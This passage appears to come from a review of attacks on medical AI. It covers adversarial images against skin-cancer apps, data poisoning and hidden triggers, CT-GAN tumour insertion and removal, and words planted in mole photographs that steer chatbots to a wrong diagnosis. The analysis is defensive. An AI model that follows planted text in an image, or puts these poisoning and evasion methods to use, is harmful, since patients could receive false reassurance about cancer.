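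Wei and colleagues extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps. Other teams searched in different ways, so comparing the totals can't show whether developers have become more careful. iPhone apps are harder to survey because Apple encrypts them. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) covers the hundreds of models that Apple builds into its devices, but not the models inside health apps.

### Skin cancer apps built on public models

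Huang, Hu and Chen attacked ten apps, using ten images per app and 11 attack methods. They computed the perturbations on the public model each developer had started from. On average, 23% of the altered images fooled the apps, compared with 7% when the perturbations were computed on a randomly chosen public model. The attacks worked best on Palm Doctor, a skin cancer app, where the rates were 57% and 31%. Its model was 98% similar to the public original because the developer had added little more than a final layer.

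The 31% probably reflects errors that Palm Doctor makes without any attack. With ten of the 11 methods, the randomly chosen model produced exactly three errors in ten images, which suggests that the app would have misread the same three images unaltered. The paper gives no error rate for the unaltered images. If the app did misread three of them, the better-informed attacks fooled it on about 39% of the images it would otherwise have read correctly.

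In 2022, Huang and Chen reported fooling 38 of 53 apps that developers had built on public models. One skin cancer app misread 47 of 50 altered pictures of melanoma, compared with about 30 under the 2021 method. The attack failed on some other apps because there were too few public images of the relevant condition, such as prostate cancer. Skin apps lack this protection because anyone can download thousands of labelled skin pictures.

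The published screenshot from that app also shows a fault unrelated to the attack. For one altered image of a melanoma, the model assigned 66% to "not recognised" and 19% to melanoma, but the app reported that the user had healthy skin. Any poor photograph might produce the same false reassurance, and asking for another picture would be an easy fix.

*Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (2022) reports less alarming results, covering 245 models from 62,583 apps. Standard attack programs could directly attack only 16 of the models, and the team's own method raised that to 116, just under half. Zhou and colleagues' later results make it unwise to rely on models being this hard to attack.

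### Protecting the file

Encryption protects a stored model, but the phone has to decrypt the model to run it. Sun and colleagues report recovering models from 66% of the apps that encrypted them, and the 18 models they recovered were used in 347 apps. Since 347 is only about 40% of all the apps with encrypted models, the 66% presumably refers to the apps they ran.

A stronger option is to run the model in a part of the phone's hardware that other software cannot read. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a way to do this for language models. It is harder for apps that rely on the phone's graphics processor, as 54% of those in Sun and colleagues' collection did, because the protected area cannot easily use that processor. Even perfect hardware protection would hide only the weights, so the phone's owner could still submit any number of pictures to the model without a server counting them.

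Some protections benefit only the developer. *THEMIS* describes a watermark that an app store could add to a model to prove who owns it. The watermark is a hidden trigger that makes the model give a prearranged wrong answer for any image containing it. The team tested three versions on a skin cancer model, which classified melanoma images containing the trigger as dermatofibromas, moles or vascular lesions, all of which are benign. Anyone who learned the trigger could use it to hide a cancer. The best version also reduced accuracy on everyday images by up to 12.8 percentage points when the store lacked the original training data. A medical developer would do better to prove ownership some other way.

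### Training against the worst change

If the attacker may have the file, the developer can try to make the model itself more resistant. Ordinary training adjusts the weights *w* to make the average error on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for the worst change to each image within a limit, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image:

minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ max L(w; x + δ, y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

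Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct diagnosis, δ is the perturbation, and *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is.

The weighted-sum model shows why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs. Suppose melanomas differ from benign moles by an average of 0.005 in each of 10,000 pixels, and each pixel has a weight of 0.001. Together, these differences shift the score by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.005, or 0.05, in the right direction. If ε is 0.01, an attacker can use the same pixels to shift it by 0.10 in the wrong direction. Adversarial training therefore pushes those weights towards zero, and the model loses evidence that helps it classify unaltered photographs. The model keeps features that differ between melanomas and moles by more than the attacker can change them.

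For a deep network, no formula gives the worst change, so the training program approximates it by taking several small steps along the slopes and pulling any pixel that goes past the limit back to it. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) reports that this method made training a skin lesion classifier take about 1.8 times as long, and that it reduced the success of attacks by 58% and accuracy on clean images by 12%.

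### Do small networks resist less?

Accuracy losses varied far more in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, the December 2025 comparison of network designs for skin cancer. The team trained five networks on 2,637 dermoscopic images labelled benign or malignant and tested them on another 660. The white-box attacks could change each pixel by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps. The last column shows accuracy under the strongest attack reported.

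| Network | Ordinary training, clean images | Adversarial training, clean images | Adversarial training, one-step attack | Adversarial training, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 82.3% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 89.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% | 47.0% |
| ResNet50 | 88.9% | 60.2% | 82.7% | 27.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 46.5% | 80.8% | 7.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 0.2% |

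ConvNeXt led the two networks that the team classed as mobile-optimised, EfficientNet-B2 by 66 percentage points and MobileNetV2 by 74. MobileNetV2 classified one of the 660 attacked images correctly. The abstract gives ConvNeXt's lead over mobile-optimised networks as "over 25%", but that is its lead over DenseNet121, which is not a mobile design.

Parts of the table suggest something went wrong. After adversarial training, three networks did better on attacked images than on clean ones, although an attack should make the task harder. The one-step attack uses the correct diagnosis to compute its perturbation, so the networks may have learned to infer the diagnosis from the perturbation, or the training or testing may have been faulty. EfficientNet-B2's accuracy of 46.5% on clean images is lower than the roughly 55% that a program would get by calling every lesion benign. Its AUC of 0.39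 means it usually ranked a benign lesion as more suspicious than a malignant one. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well small networks can resist attack.

MobileNetV2 is better evidence, since it had an AUC of 0.89 on clean images and failed almost completely under attack. But the team trained each network only once, on one collection of images, and with perturbations half as large as those in the test. MobileNetV2 might have done better against perturbations of the size it had trained on. The team suspects that the failure comes from the simplified calculations that make mobile networks fast. A small network may also have too little capacity to learn both to diagnose and to resist attacks.

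The result matters for phones because MobileNet was the most common starting point in both of Huang's app collections. A developer who moves a skin model from a server to a phone may both give attackers the weights and switch to a network that is harder to defend. Before relying on adversarial training, the developer should test the exact version that will go into the app and count missed melanomas separately.

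### Learning from users' uploads

The company that runs the server can also retrain the model on its customers' photographs. This could improve the model, since home photographs differ from the clinic images in public collections, but it lets any customer influence what the model learns. An attacker who submits poisoned images can affect other patients without access to their phones.

How easily an attacker can corrupt the model through retraining depends on who supplies the diagnosis for each image. If the app asks users what their doctor said, an attacker controls both the image and the label. If the company uses the model's own answers as labels, a photograph that the model misclassifies becomes a training example that reinforces the mistake. If a dermatologist labels every image, the attacker needs pictures that look normal to the dermatologist but mislead the network in training.

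A small number of poisoned images can be enough to manipulate a model if they share a feature that legitimate images lack. To teach a model that ordinary melanomas are benign, an attacker has to outweigh all the correctly labelled melanomas. It is easier to link a rare mark in the corner of the picture to the label "benign", because no other images contain the mark. If 40 of 20,000 uploads contain the mark and all 40 are labelled "benign", they make up only 0.2% of the data. Because ordinary test images lack the mark, the model's measured accuracy may hardly change. The share of poisoned data is therefore a poor measure of the danger, though this example does not establish that 40 images would succeed against a particular model.

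The medical evidence is imprecise. Gerhart and Iyangar altered skin images with Nightshade, a tool for spoiling pictures that AI developers collect without consent. Precision and recall fell after they trained a ResNet-50 on the altered images, but the paper does not state how many they altered. Their figures for adversarial training concern attacks on a finished model, so they don't show that it protects against poisoned training data. Wei and colleagues made hidden triggers work in experiments on real app models, but they retrained the models themselves and did not have to get anything past a provider.

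A provider can make poisoning harder by checking new uploads before training on them. It can limit how many images one account contributes, look for clusters of near-identical pictures, and accept a diagnosis only from a clinician or a biopsy report. It can also train one version of the model with the latest batch and one without, and investigate photographs that the two classify differently. Testing on a fixed private set of images would catch a general loss of accuracy, but would probably miss a trigger that the set doesn't contain.

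### Pooling learning across clinics

Clinics that can't share patients' images can use federated learning instead. Each clinic trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends back only the changes to the weights, and a central server averages them. With 20 equally weighted clinics:

new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₀) / 20

Suppose 19 clinics propose raising a particular weight by 0.01, and a dishonest 20th clinic proposes raising it by 2. If the server averages the proposals, the weight rises by 0.11, about 11 times what the honest clinics proposed. If the server first caps every change at 0.02, the weight rises by only 0.0105. If it takes the median instead, the weight rises by 0.01, and the dishonest clinic has no effect on it. Small false changes can still add up over many rounds, and the median fails once an attacker controls most of the participants. An attacker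 is unlikely to control most of 20 clinics, but controlling most of the phones is easier if anyone can open accounts.

Such checks can also exclude honest clinics. If most of the network's patients have light skin, a clinic whose patients mostly have dark skin will send unusual updates for good reasons, and a filter that discards outliers would remove the updates the model most needs to learn from. The server's operators should therefore ask the clinic about an unusual update before rejecting it.

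Secure aggregation, a privacy measure, combines the clinics' model updates so that the server sees only their total. This keeps the server from inferring patient details from one clinic's update, but it also keeps the server from seeing which clinic sent a manipulated update. In the usual form of federated learning, every participant receives the whole model in order to train it, so each clinic or phone has the same white-box access as the owner of an on-device app. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of 61 studies, instead describes federated learning as splitting the model among the participants, which would make it harder to copy.

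The same review describes two groups of defences from earlier work. One detects abnormal behaviour, which takes more computing, and the other builds models that keep working after someone has tampered with them. Neither is certain to work against a carefully hidden trigger, so providers also need to keep earlier versions of the model and a record of the data or updates used to produce each one. A company that runs the model on a server can restore the last clean version for everyone at once, but if the model is on phones, patients who are offline or have turned off updates will keep using the poisoned version.

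## Scans altered before a remote radiologist reads them

Patients rarely handle the file from a hospital scan, so the people best placed to alter it are insiders and intruders on the hospital's network. Even a trained radiologist may miss the change when reading remotely, because they cannot examine the patient and have no easy way to tell whether the image on the screen is the one the scanner produced.

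### From the scanner to a distant reader

A technician runs the scanner from a nearby computer, which packages the images with the patient's details in the DICOM format and sends them over the hospital network to an archive. The radiologist opens them in a viewer, which may be on a hospital workstation, a home computer, a web browser or a phone. Huq and Alves's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* lists cloud archives and remote consultation as further connections to the outside world. Patients and outside doctors still bring in some scans on disc.

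An AI tool can analyze the same scans that the radiologist reads. KLAS Research, which studies health technology, describes routers that send each scan to the archive and the AI tool at the same time. The radiologist may then see the tool's findings next to the images.

If someone alters a scan before it reaches the router, the model and the radiologist receive the same false picture, so their agreement doesn't show that the scan is genuine. If someone alters only the model's copy after routing, the radiologist still sees the original. Altering only the radiologist's copy may make the model's answer conflict with what the radiologist sees, which gives the hospital a reason to check.

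### Adding and removing lung tumours

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues describe software they built to add lung nodules to CT scans or remove them. Nodules are small lumps, and the larger ones may be cancer. The software uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other, one to produce fake images and the other to tell them from real ones. The software cuts a small block out of the scan, blanks its centre and has the first network fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One version was trained on large nodules and fills the gap with a tumour, while the other was trained on tiny harmless ones and fills it with healthy-looking tissue. The rest of the scan is unchanged, including the anatomy that identifies the patient.

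With a hospital's permission, the team tested whether an intruder could reach scans on their way to the archive. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images on the internal network. The scanner's computer had sent the images twice. It sent them unencrypted to a viewing service, then sent them to the archive over a connection that should have hidden the contents but left them readable. The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

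The deception experiment used scans from a public collection. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 chest scans without knowing that any had been altered. The team gave the same scans to a screening model that had won a million-dollar lung cancer competition in 2017.

| Scans, with no warning given | Wrong answer | Radiologists' readings | Screening model |
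|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | Cancer | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | No cancer | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| 10 unaltered, with cancer | No cancer | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 unaltered, without cancer | Cancer | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

The radiologists and the model made almost no mistakes on unaltered scans, so the tampering explains nearly all the errors. The detailed results show that the model still reported cancer in four of the 30 scans from which the team had removed it, although the paper's text describes the model as completely fooled. The text also gives the radiologists' error rate on those scans as 94%, while the table gives 90%.

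The radiologists judged that a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all of them needed follow-up. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was noise where the software had removed a nodule.

The team then told the three radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed. Elsewhere the paper gives 70% and 90%, probably because those figures include the screening model. The three radiologists made 15 readings in each group, of which nine were wrong for added cancer and 13 for removed cancer. If the model also got all five scans wrong in each group, the totals would be 14 and 18 out of 20, or 70% and 90%. Five scans of each kind is a small sample.

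Removed nodules were especially hard to detect. In 30 judgements on places where the software had erased a nodule, the warned radiologists recognised the removal twice. They also reported five removals where nothing had been erased. A fake tumour gives a suspicious reader something to examine, and it leads to more tests, such as a repeat scan or a biopsy, which may expose it. A patient whose tumour has been erased from the scan may go home without further tests, so the removal is less likely to be discovered before the disease progresses.

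Mirsky and colleagues trained their software on the same public collection that supplied the test scans, which favoured the attacker. An intruder at a hospital with different scanners might produce less convincing fakes.

They also compared CT-GAN with a simpler program that pasted a real nodule into a healthy scan. One radiologist identified all ten pasted nodules but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The team concluded that pasting cannot trick a radiologist, whereas CT-GAN succeeds nearly every time. But this radiologist was looking for fakes, so the fair comparison is with CT-GAN's 60% success rate against radiologists who had been warned.

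An attacker may no longer need to build special software. Image editors that follow written instructions can now convincingly add lesions to real scans or remove them, according to *MedForge* (Chen, He et al., 2026).

### Can radiologists learn to spot the fakes?

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used GANs to make similar changes to mammograms (breast X-rays) in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained a cancer detection model, then altered the 363 test images it had classified correctly. The alterations changed the model's classification of 251 images (69.1%).

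That figure mostly reflects false alarms, because healthy images outnumbered cancers by seven to one. When the software removed a cancer, the model reported a healthy breast in 42 of 44 images (95.5%). When the software added one, the model reported cancer in 209 of 319 (65.5%). Even on the unaltered images, the model missed 30 of the 74 cancers.

Five breast radiologists then tried to tell altered mammograms from genuine ones, without making a diagnosis. They first judged 436 images, half of them altered. After training on 100 examples, each showing a genuine image, its altered version and the difference between the two, they judged 440 new images, again half altered.

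| Reader's experience | Fakes spotted before training | Fakes spotted after | Genuine images recognised before | Genuine images recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Two readers spotted more fakes after training, two did about as well as before and one did worse. The reader with 13 years' experience mainly became more suspicious and called half of the genuine images fake. Only the reader with 12 years' experience clearly improved overall. The five readers' average accuracy was 64% both before and after training.

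Zhou and colleagues nevertheless consider training promising and argue that clinics could tolerate some false alarms. That is doubtful when fakes are rare. If someone altered one mammogram in 10,000, the study's best reader, who had seven years' experience, would have a 70% chance of spotting it. She would also call about 500 genuine images (5%) fake.

The team points out that, in practice, radiologists can also use a patient's history, notes and earlier images, which can reveal that someone has substituted a different image. This information may also help expose an altered image, since a large tumour that was absent a few months earlier should be checked, as should one that appears in only one of two views of the breast. A remote radiologist can compare a scan with earlier images only if the hospital sends them, and an intruder who controls the archive could alter those too.

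Radiologists have been somewhat better at detecting fully synthetic images. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes an experiment by Tordjman and colleagues with 17 radiologists, 41% of whom noticed without prompting that some X-rays came from ChatGPT. Once the radiologists knew the set contained synthetic images, they sorted those X-rays correctly 75% of the time. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists recognised 74% of synthetic X-rays and 86% of real ones, and they reached 96.7% accuracy when they voted as a group. These results probably overstate how well radiologists would detect tampering, because a synthetic X-ray can contain flaws anywhere, whereas an altered scan is genuine except in one small area.

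Software may be better than people at detecting altered scans. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a detector that outperformed human experts on several types of synthetic medical image. But an attacker can choose a generator that the detector was not trained on. *HexMIL* (2026) addresses this by training a detector on CT scans altered by one type of generator and testing it on scans altered by others.

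### When a second reader helps

Fabricated anatomy can mislead both the model and the radiologist because the image itself contains false evidence. A model that reports cancer in a scan with a convincing fake tumour has interpreted the image correctly, as the watches did with the fake pulse. In the mammography study, the model distinguished fake cancers from fake healthy breasts better than real cancers from real healthy breasts, with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.82 respectively.

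An imperceptible perturbation affects only the model. The radiologist still sees the tumour and, as Zhou and colleagues point out, may notice that the model's answer does not match it. A human second reader is therefore a good defence against this kind of attack if they judge the scan independently. The defence fails if the hospital lets the model decide which scans need no human reading. It is weaker if the model sets the order of the queue, since a scan wrongly called normal may wait for days.

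### Signing and encrypting a scan

Scans are usually encrypted in transit with TLS, which DICOM has supported since 2000. Someone on the network can't read an encrypted scan or alter it unnoticed. But TLS protects the scan only during each transfer, and the archive decrypts it on arrival. An intruder who can write to the archive can still replace the stored copy.

A digital signature stays with the file. The scanner computes a hash of the scan and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the scanner holds. The radiologist's viewer computes the hash again and uses a matching public key to check the signature. Someone who alters the scan can compute a new hash, but can't sign it without the private key. If the scanner had signed each scan and the viewer had checked the signature, a CT-GAN alteration made between the two would have failed the check, as would a scan that a patient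 had edited on a disc.

A signature, like a hash computed at capture, can't reveal tampering that happened before it was created. If malicious software on the scanner's computer alters the scan before it is signed, or if the hospital signs scans at the archive and someone alters them on the way there, the signature certifies the altered version. Someone who steals the private key can sign anything, and malicious software in the viewer can change the image after the signature is checked.

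An attacker can also delete the signature. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, point out that this works wherever signed and unsigned scans circulate together, because a missing signature arouses no suspicion. To prevent this, the hospital would have to reject or at least flag unsigned scans, which is difficult while many scanners can't sign their images. One proposal in their review is to connect each such scanner to a small computer that signs the images and passes them on. Watermarks hidden in the image are harder to remove, but they degrade the picture and have no common standard.

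DICOM has offered signatures since 2001, but hospitals have been slow to use them. Mirsky and colleagues had never seen one used in a hospital archive. Eichelberg and colleagues found that very few scanners could sign or encrypt images. Hospitals had little reason to ask for the feature while their other equipment could not use it, so manufacturers had little reason to offer it. Devices also had no accepted standard for renewing the digital certificates they use to prove their identity.

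More recent figures cover encryption, but only on systems that anyone can reach from the internet. For *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet in October 2025 and found 9,141 DICOM services, of which 410 supported TLS. Only 4,562 of the services completed a DICOM connection, and 66 of those (1.4%) did so over TLS.

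In *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) found 3,979 vulnerable DICOM systems, all of which lacked encryption and accepted connections without authentication. They had reduced their count by 39% by filtering out false results, including decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. Telling the operators led to only a modest improvement. For ethical reasons, the team did not test whether a stranger could replace a scan.

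Hospitals should not expose these systems to the internet at all, so those that do are probably less secure than average. Neither team measured how many hospitals sign their scans, so it is unclear whether signing has become more common since 2020. Brüggemann and colleagues do confirm that the standard still makes it optional. A company that reads scans remotely could help by requiring its client hospitals to sign them, which would give the hospitals a reason to demand the feature from manufacturers.

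### A detector that adds noise

Signing would also catch imperceptible perturbations added after the scanner, but a hospital without it might look for signs of tampering in the model's behaviour. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, propose adding a little random noise to each image and comparing the model's answers before and after. On a clean image, the answer should barely change. On an attacked image, they expect the noise to disrupt the perturbation and push the answer back towards the correct diagnosis. The detector raises an alarm if the answer changes by more than

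θ = 2 × std(t)

where t stands for the changes that noise causes on clean images, and std is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. If those changes follow a bell curve, about 95% of clean images stay within the limit.

The detector was tested with three network designs on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, against four standard white-box attacks. On average, it caught 94.8% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the clean ones. The 99.8% detection rate in the paper's abstract is the best result among the 36 combinations of attack, network and image type, and the worst was 81.7%.

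The main results exclude failed attacks and images that the model had misread from the start. Including both reduced detection on one chest X-ray model from about 99% to 86%. This drop matters less than it may seem, because missing a failed attack does little harm.

The more serious weakness is that none of the four attacks tried to avoid the detector. They stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, which can leave an image so close to the threshold that a slight disturbance may easily change the answer back. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep altering the image until the wrong answer was stable.

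Adding random noise may not undo an attack at all. In the first chapter's mole example, the aligned change lowered the score from 0.3 to −0.2, and random noise three times as large would typically shift it by only about 0.007. The aligned change remains in the image after the noise is added, so the score stays near −0.2 and the detector misses the attack. In a deep network, the detector must therefore rely on the ways the network differs from a simple weighted sum, and perhaps also on the attacks having stopped early.

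Most of Han and colleagues' altered heart tracings remained effective as attacks despite added noise, although the team had not designed them to defeat a detector like this one.

In discussing the method's limitations, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska call it "difficult" to create an attack that resists noise, but in the conclusion they refer to an "inability to craft an adaptive attack". They tested neither claim. They acknowledge that the detector would be less reliable against patches, although they expect a radiologist to see those. They do not discuss fabricated anatomy, which would probably also evade the detector, since a little noise should affect a convincing fake tumour no more than a real one.

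To test the claim that the attack is difficult, researchers would have to give the attacker full knowledge of the model, the noise and the alarm threshold. The attacker would then search for a perturbation, within the same size limit as before, that produces a wrong diagnosis across many noisy copies of the image without setting off the alarm. An attack should count as successful only if it does both, and the results should show missed disease separately from false alarms. The researchers would need to keep increasing the attacker's effort until the success rate stopped rising. They should also confirm that the attack succeeds when there is no limit on how much it can change the image. If it fails even then, the attack is faulty and the test is weak evidence about the defence.

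A good result would show that the detector had withstood the strongest attacks tried so far, ideally carried out by an independent team. Claiming that no adaptive attack is possible would require a mathematical proof covering every perturbation up to a stated size, and the paper does not include one.

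## Skin photographs sent to general chatbots

People increasingly show photographs of their moles to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude instead of using an app with a dedicated classifier. These chatbots run on vision–language models, which can read text in images, so a single word typed onto the photograph may lead to a wrong diagnosis. Fooling the software that reads hospital scans, by contrast, took a trained image generator or a computed perturbation.

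### Words and pixels in one stream

A skin classifier turns pixel values into scores for a fixed list of diagnoses. If someone writes "benign" in the corner of the photograph, the classifier processes the word as a few dark marks. It can associate those marks with a diagnosis only if similar marks appeared with that diagnosis in its training images.

A vision–language model cuts a picture into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers. It processes these lists together with those for the words of the user's question, then writes an answer. Because its training pictures contained a lot of text, it learned to read signs, labels and captions, which helps when a patient photographs a medicine bottle or a laboratory report. But a word in a photograph can also influence the answer much as a word in the question would.

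Besides the pixels, a photograph's file holds metadata such as the date, the camera model and sometimes a caption. The model receives this information only if the chatbot's software extracts it and passes it on as text, and the user usually can't tell whether that happens.

Either route allows prompt injection through a photograph. The attacker needs no mathematics, only access to the picture before it reaches the chatbot.

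### One word on 52 lesions

The main test on skin lesions comes from Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*. They took 52 dermoscopic images from the public ISIC archive, 26 of invasive melanomas and 26 of benign moles, all with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. In April 2026 they submitted the images to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through the consumer web interfaces.

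The team gave each model four versions of every image: one unaltered, one with a small word in a corner, one with the word in the file's metadata, and one with it in both places. The word was always the wrong diagnosis, so melanomas carried "benign" and benign moles carried "malign". The team asked about each version three times, which gave 156 answers per model and condition. The models had to choose between benign and malignant, state their confidence from 0 to 100, and fill in seven other fields, such as the patient's age and the size of the lesion.

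| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, unaltered image | 62.2% | 59.0% | 58.3% |
| Melanomas recognised, unaltered image | 16 of 26 | 4 of 26 | 10 of 26 |
| Benign moles recognised, unaltered image | 17 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 20 of 26 |
| Correct answers, word in the image | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Correct answers, word in the metadata | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answers, word in both | 0% | 0% | 0% |
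| Mean stated confidence, unaltered image | 69.1 | 86.9 | 72.1 |
| Mean stated confidence, with the word | 66.3–71.4 | 86.5–89.4 | 75.3–82.4 |

(The counts of melanomas and moles use each model's majority answer over three rounds.)

The planted word also made the models' answers more consistent. On unaltered images, a model gave conflicting answers across three rounds for 15% to 25% of the lesions. With the planted word, this happened for no more than 2%. A worried user who gets the same answer three times may mistake the repetition for a sign of reliability.

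Average accuracy on the seven other fields barely fell, from 45.9% to 44.3%, and only the estimates of lesion size became measurably worse. Güler and colleagues point out that a reader would get a wrong diagnosis inside an otherwise plausible description. These descriptions were still often inaccurate, partly because some fields, such as family history, cover things that no photograph of a mole can show.

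### What zero accuracy measures

A model guessing at random between the two possible answers would be right half the time. It could score zero only if its answers followed something that was always wrong. Across the nine combinations of model and planted word, 1,400 of the models' 1,404 answers matched the planted word.

A simple formula separates the models' behaviour from the design of the test. Let *d* be the share of cases in which a model follows the word, *q* the chance that the word is right, and *a* the model's accuracy when it ignores the word:

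accuracy = d × q + (1 − d) × a

Here *q* was zero, the pooled accuracy was about 0.3%, and *a* was about 60%, so *d* was about 99.5%. If the models would follow a truthful word just as readily, writing the correct diagnosis on every image would have raised their accuracy to nearly 100%, and choosing "benign" or "malign" by coin toss would have brought it to about 50%. The fall from 60% to nearly zero therefore depends as much on the choice of word as on the models. The study did not test truthful or randomly chosen words.

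The paper calls its design a worst case because the attacker has to know the true diagnosis. An attacker who only wants to reassure people falsely doesn't need to know it. If he wrote "benign" on all 52 images, the models would get every mole right and every melanoma wrong. Accuracy would fall only from 60% to about 50%, but Claude would miss 26 melanomas instead of 10, and GPT-5.4 would miss 26 instead of 16. Gemini already missed 22 with no word on the images.

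Those misses affect how the results should be interpreted, because the models showed little skill even on unaltered images. When each lesion is counted once, Gemini and GPT-5.4 were each right on 30 of 52 unaltered images. The 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 70%, so neither model demonstrably did better than guessing. The images were hard because many of the benign moles were atypical, and the models had no option to answer "don't know".

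Other experiments suggest that chatbots required to fill in a form give answers that have little to do with the image. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told the same three models that an image was attached when none was. When the user claimed to be a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", Claude named melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. In 62 of those, it entered melanoma in the diagnosis field even though its explanation acknowledged that the image was missing. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. GPT-5.4 named a skin disease in about half of its replies, and Gemini almost never did.

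Letting a model abstain does not always stop it from diagnosing disease it cannot see. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026), models could answer "unsure" about brain scans. Some still named a type of tumour in up to 76.1% of cases after the team removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), a model diagnosed 88% of 200 skin images in which a mask hid the lesion. A model that gives a diagnosis without seeing the disease can probably also be swayed by a word that suggests one.

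### What a random or truthful word does

Nobody appears to have repeated the skin experiment with the controls it lacked. Searches of two research databases also found no repeat on models released since April 2026, but they did not cover news sites or the wider web. The closest substitute is on a different task, telling photographs from AI-generated pictures.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, wrote various texts on such pictures and tested several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They counted only pictures that a model had first judged correctly. With GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, random words overturned between 0.7% and 9% of those judgements, depending on the model, the image collection and whether the picture was real. A label with the wrong answer overturned between 19% and 61%. Most of the effect on these two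 models therefore came from the label's content rather than the mere presence of text. Random words affected some of the other models more, overturning up to 25% of one specialised detector's judgements.

Lee and colleagues also put truthful labels on pictures that two specialised detectors had misjudged. The labels corrected 64% of one detector's mistakes and 61% of the other's. Random words corrected 38% and 15% respectively, so text of any kind can shift some models towards one answer. Experiments need a random-word control to measure the size of this effect.

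By the same measure, the false word in the skin study overturned every judgement that a model had first got right. One possible reason is that being asked to detect fakes gives a model reason to discount what appears in the picture, while being asked about a mole does not. Another is that the models could hardly read the lesions. Either way, the false word's near-total effect seems specific to that test, and a chatbot might respond differently to an easier lesion or a different question.

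The closest medical comparison uses whole paragraphs instead of a word. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 chest X-rays with clinical text and asked whether each X-ray was normal. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right 83% of the time, and just as accurate when given only the text. When the X-rays were paired with text from a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, their accuracy fell to 18% and 17%. This is almost exactly what the formula predicts for a model that always follows the text, given that the original text led to the right answer 83% of the time. When the original text was paired with the wrong patient's X-ray, both models' accuracy stayed at 82%.

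Unrelated text had little effect on the same two models. Their accuracy dropped by one or two percentage points when Restrepo and colleagues added five irrelevant reports, such as reports about a knee or a brain. An irrelevant word in the corner of a mole photograph would probably have little effect too.

### Is it wrong to believe a label?

Doctors annotate images, and their annotations are usually right, so it makes sense for a model that judges skin lesions poorly to defer to them, as long as nobody is planting false ones. Suppose a model judges lesions correctly 60% of the time, the labels it encounters are right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. The label is right and the model wrong in 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, of all cases, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. When the two disagree, the odds are therefore six to one in favour of the label. If the model were right 95%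 of the time, the odds would be about two to one in favour of its own judgement.

In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on photographs from real consultations, which doctors had sent to hospital dermatologists, some with notes. From the photographs alone, GPT-4.1 included the right diagnosis among its first three suggestions in 24.65% of cases. Adding notes that suggested a diagnosis raised this to 46.61%. The notes led the model to the right diagnosis in 37.5% of the cases it had got wrong from the photographs, but made it miss the diagnosis in 23.0% of those it had got right. A model trained to ignore every suggestion would avoid those misses but lose a larger number of correct diagnoses.

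The skin study still exposes a fault, because the user asked what the picture showed and the chatbots repeated what somebody had written on it, with a confidence score attached. A dermatologist who relied on a label would probably mention it and might ask who wrote it. The form in the experiment had no field for such a remark, so it is unknown whether the chatbots would have disclosed the label in an ordinary conversation.

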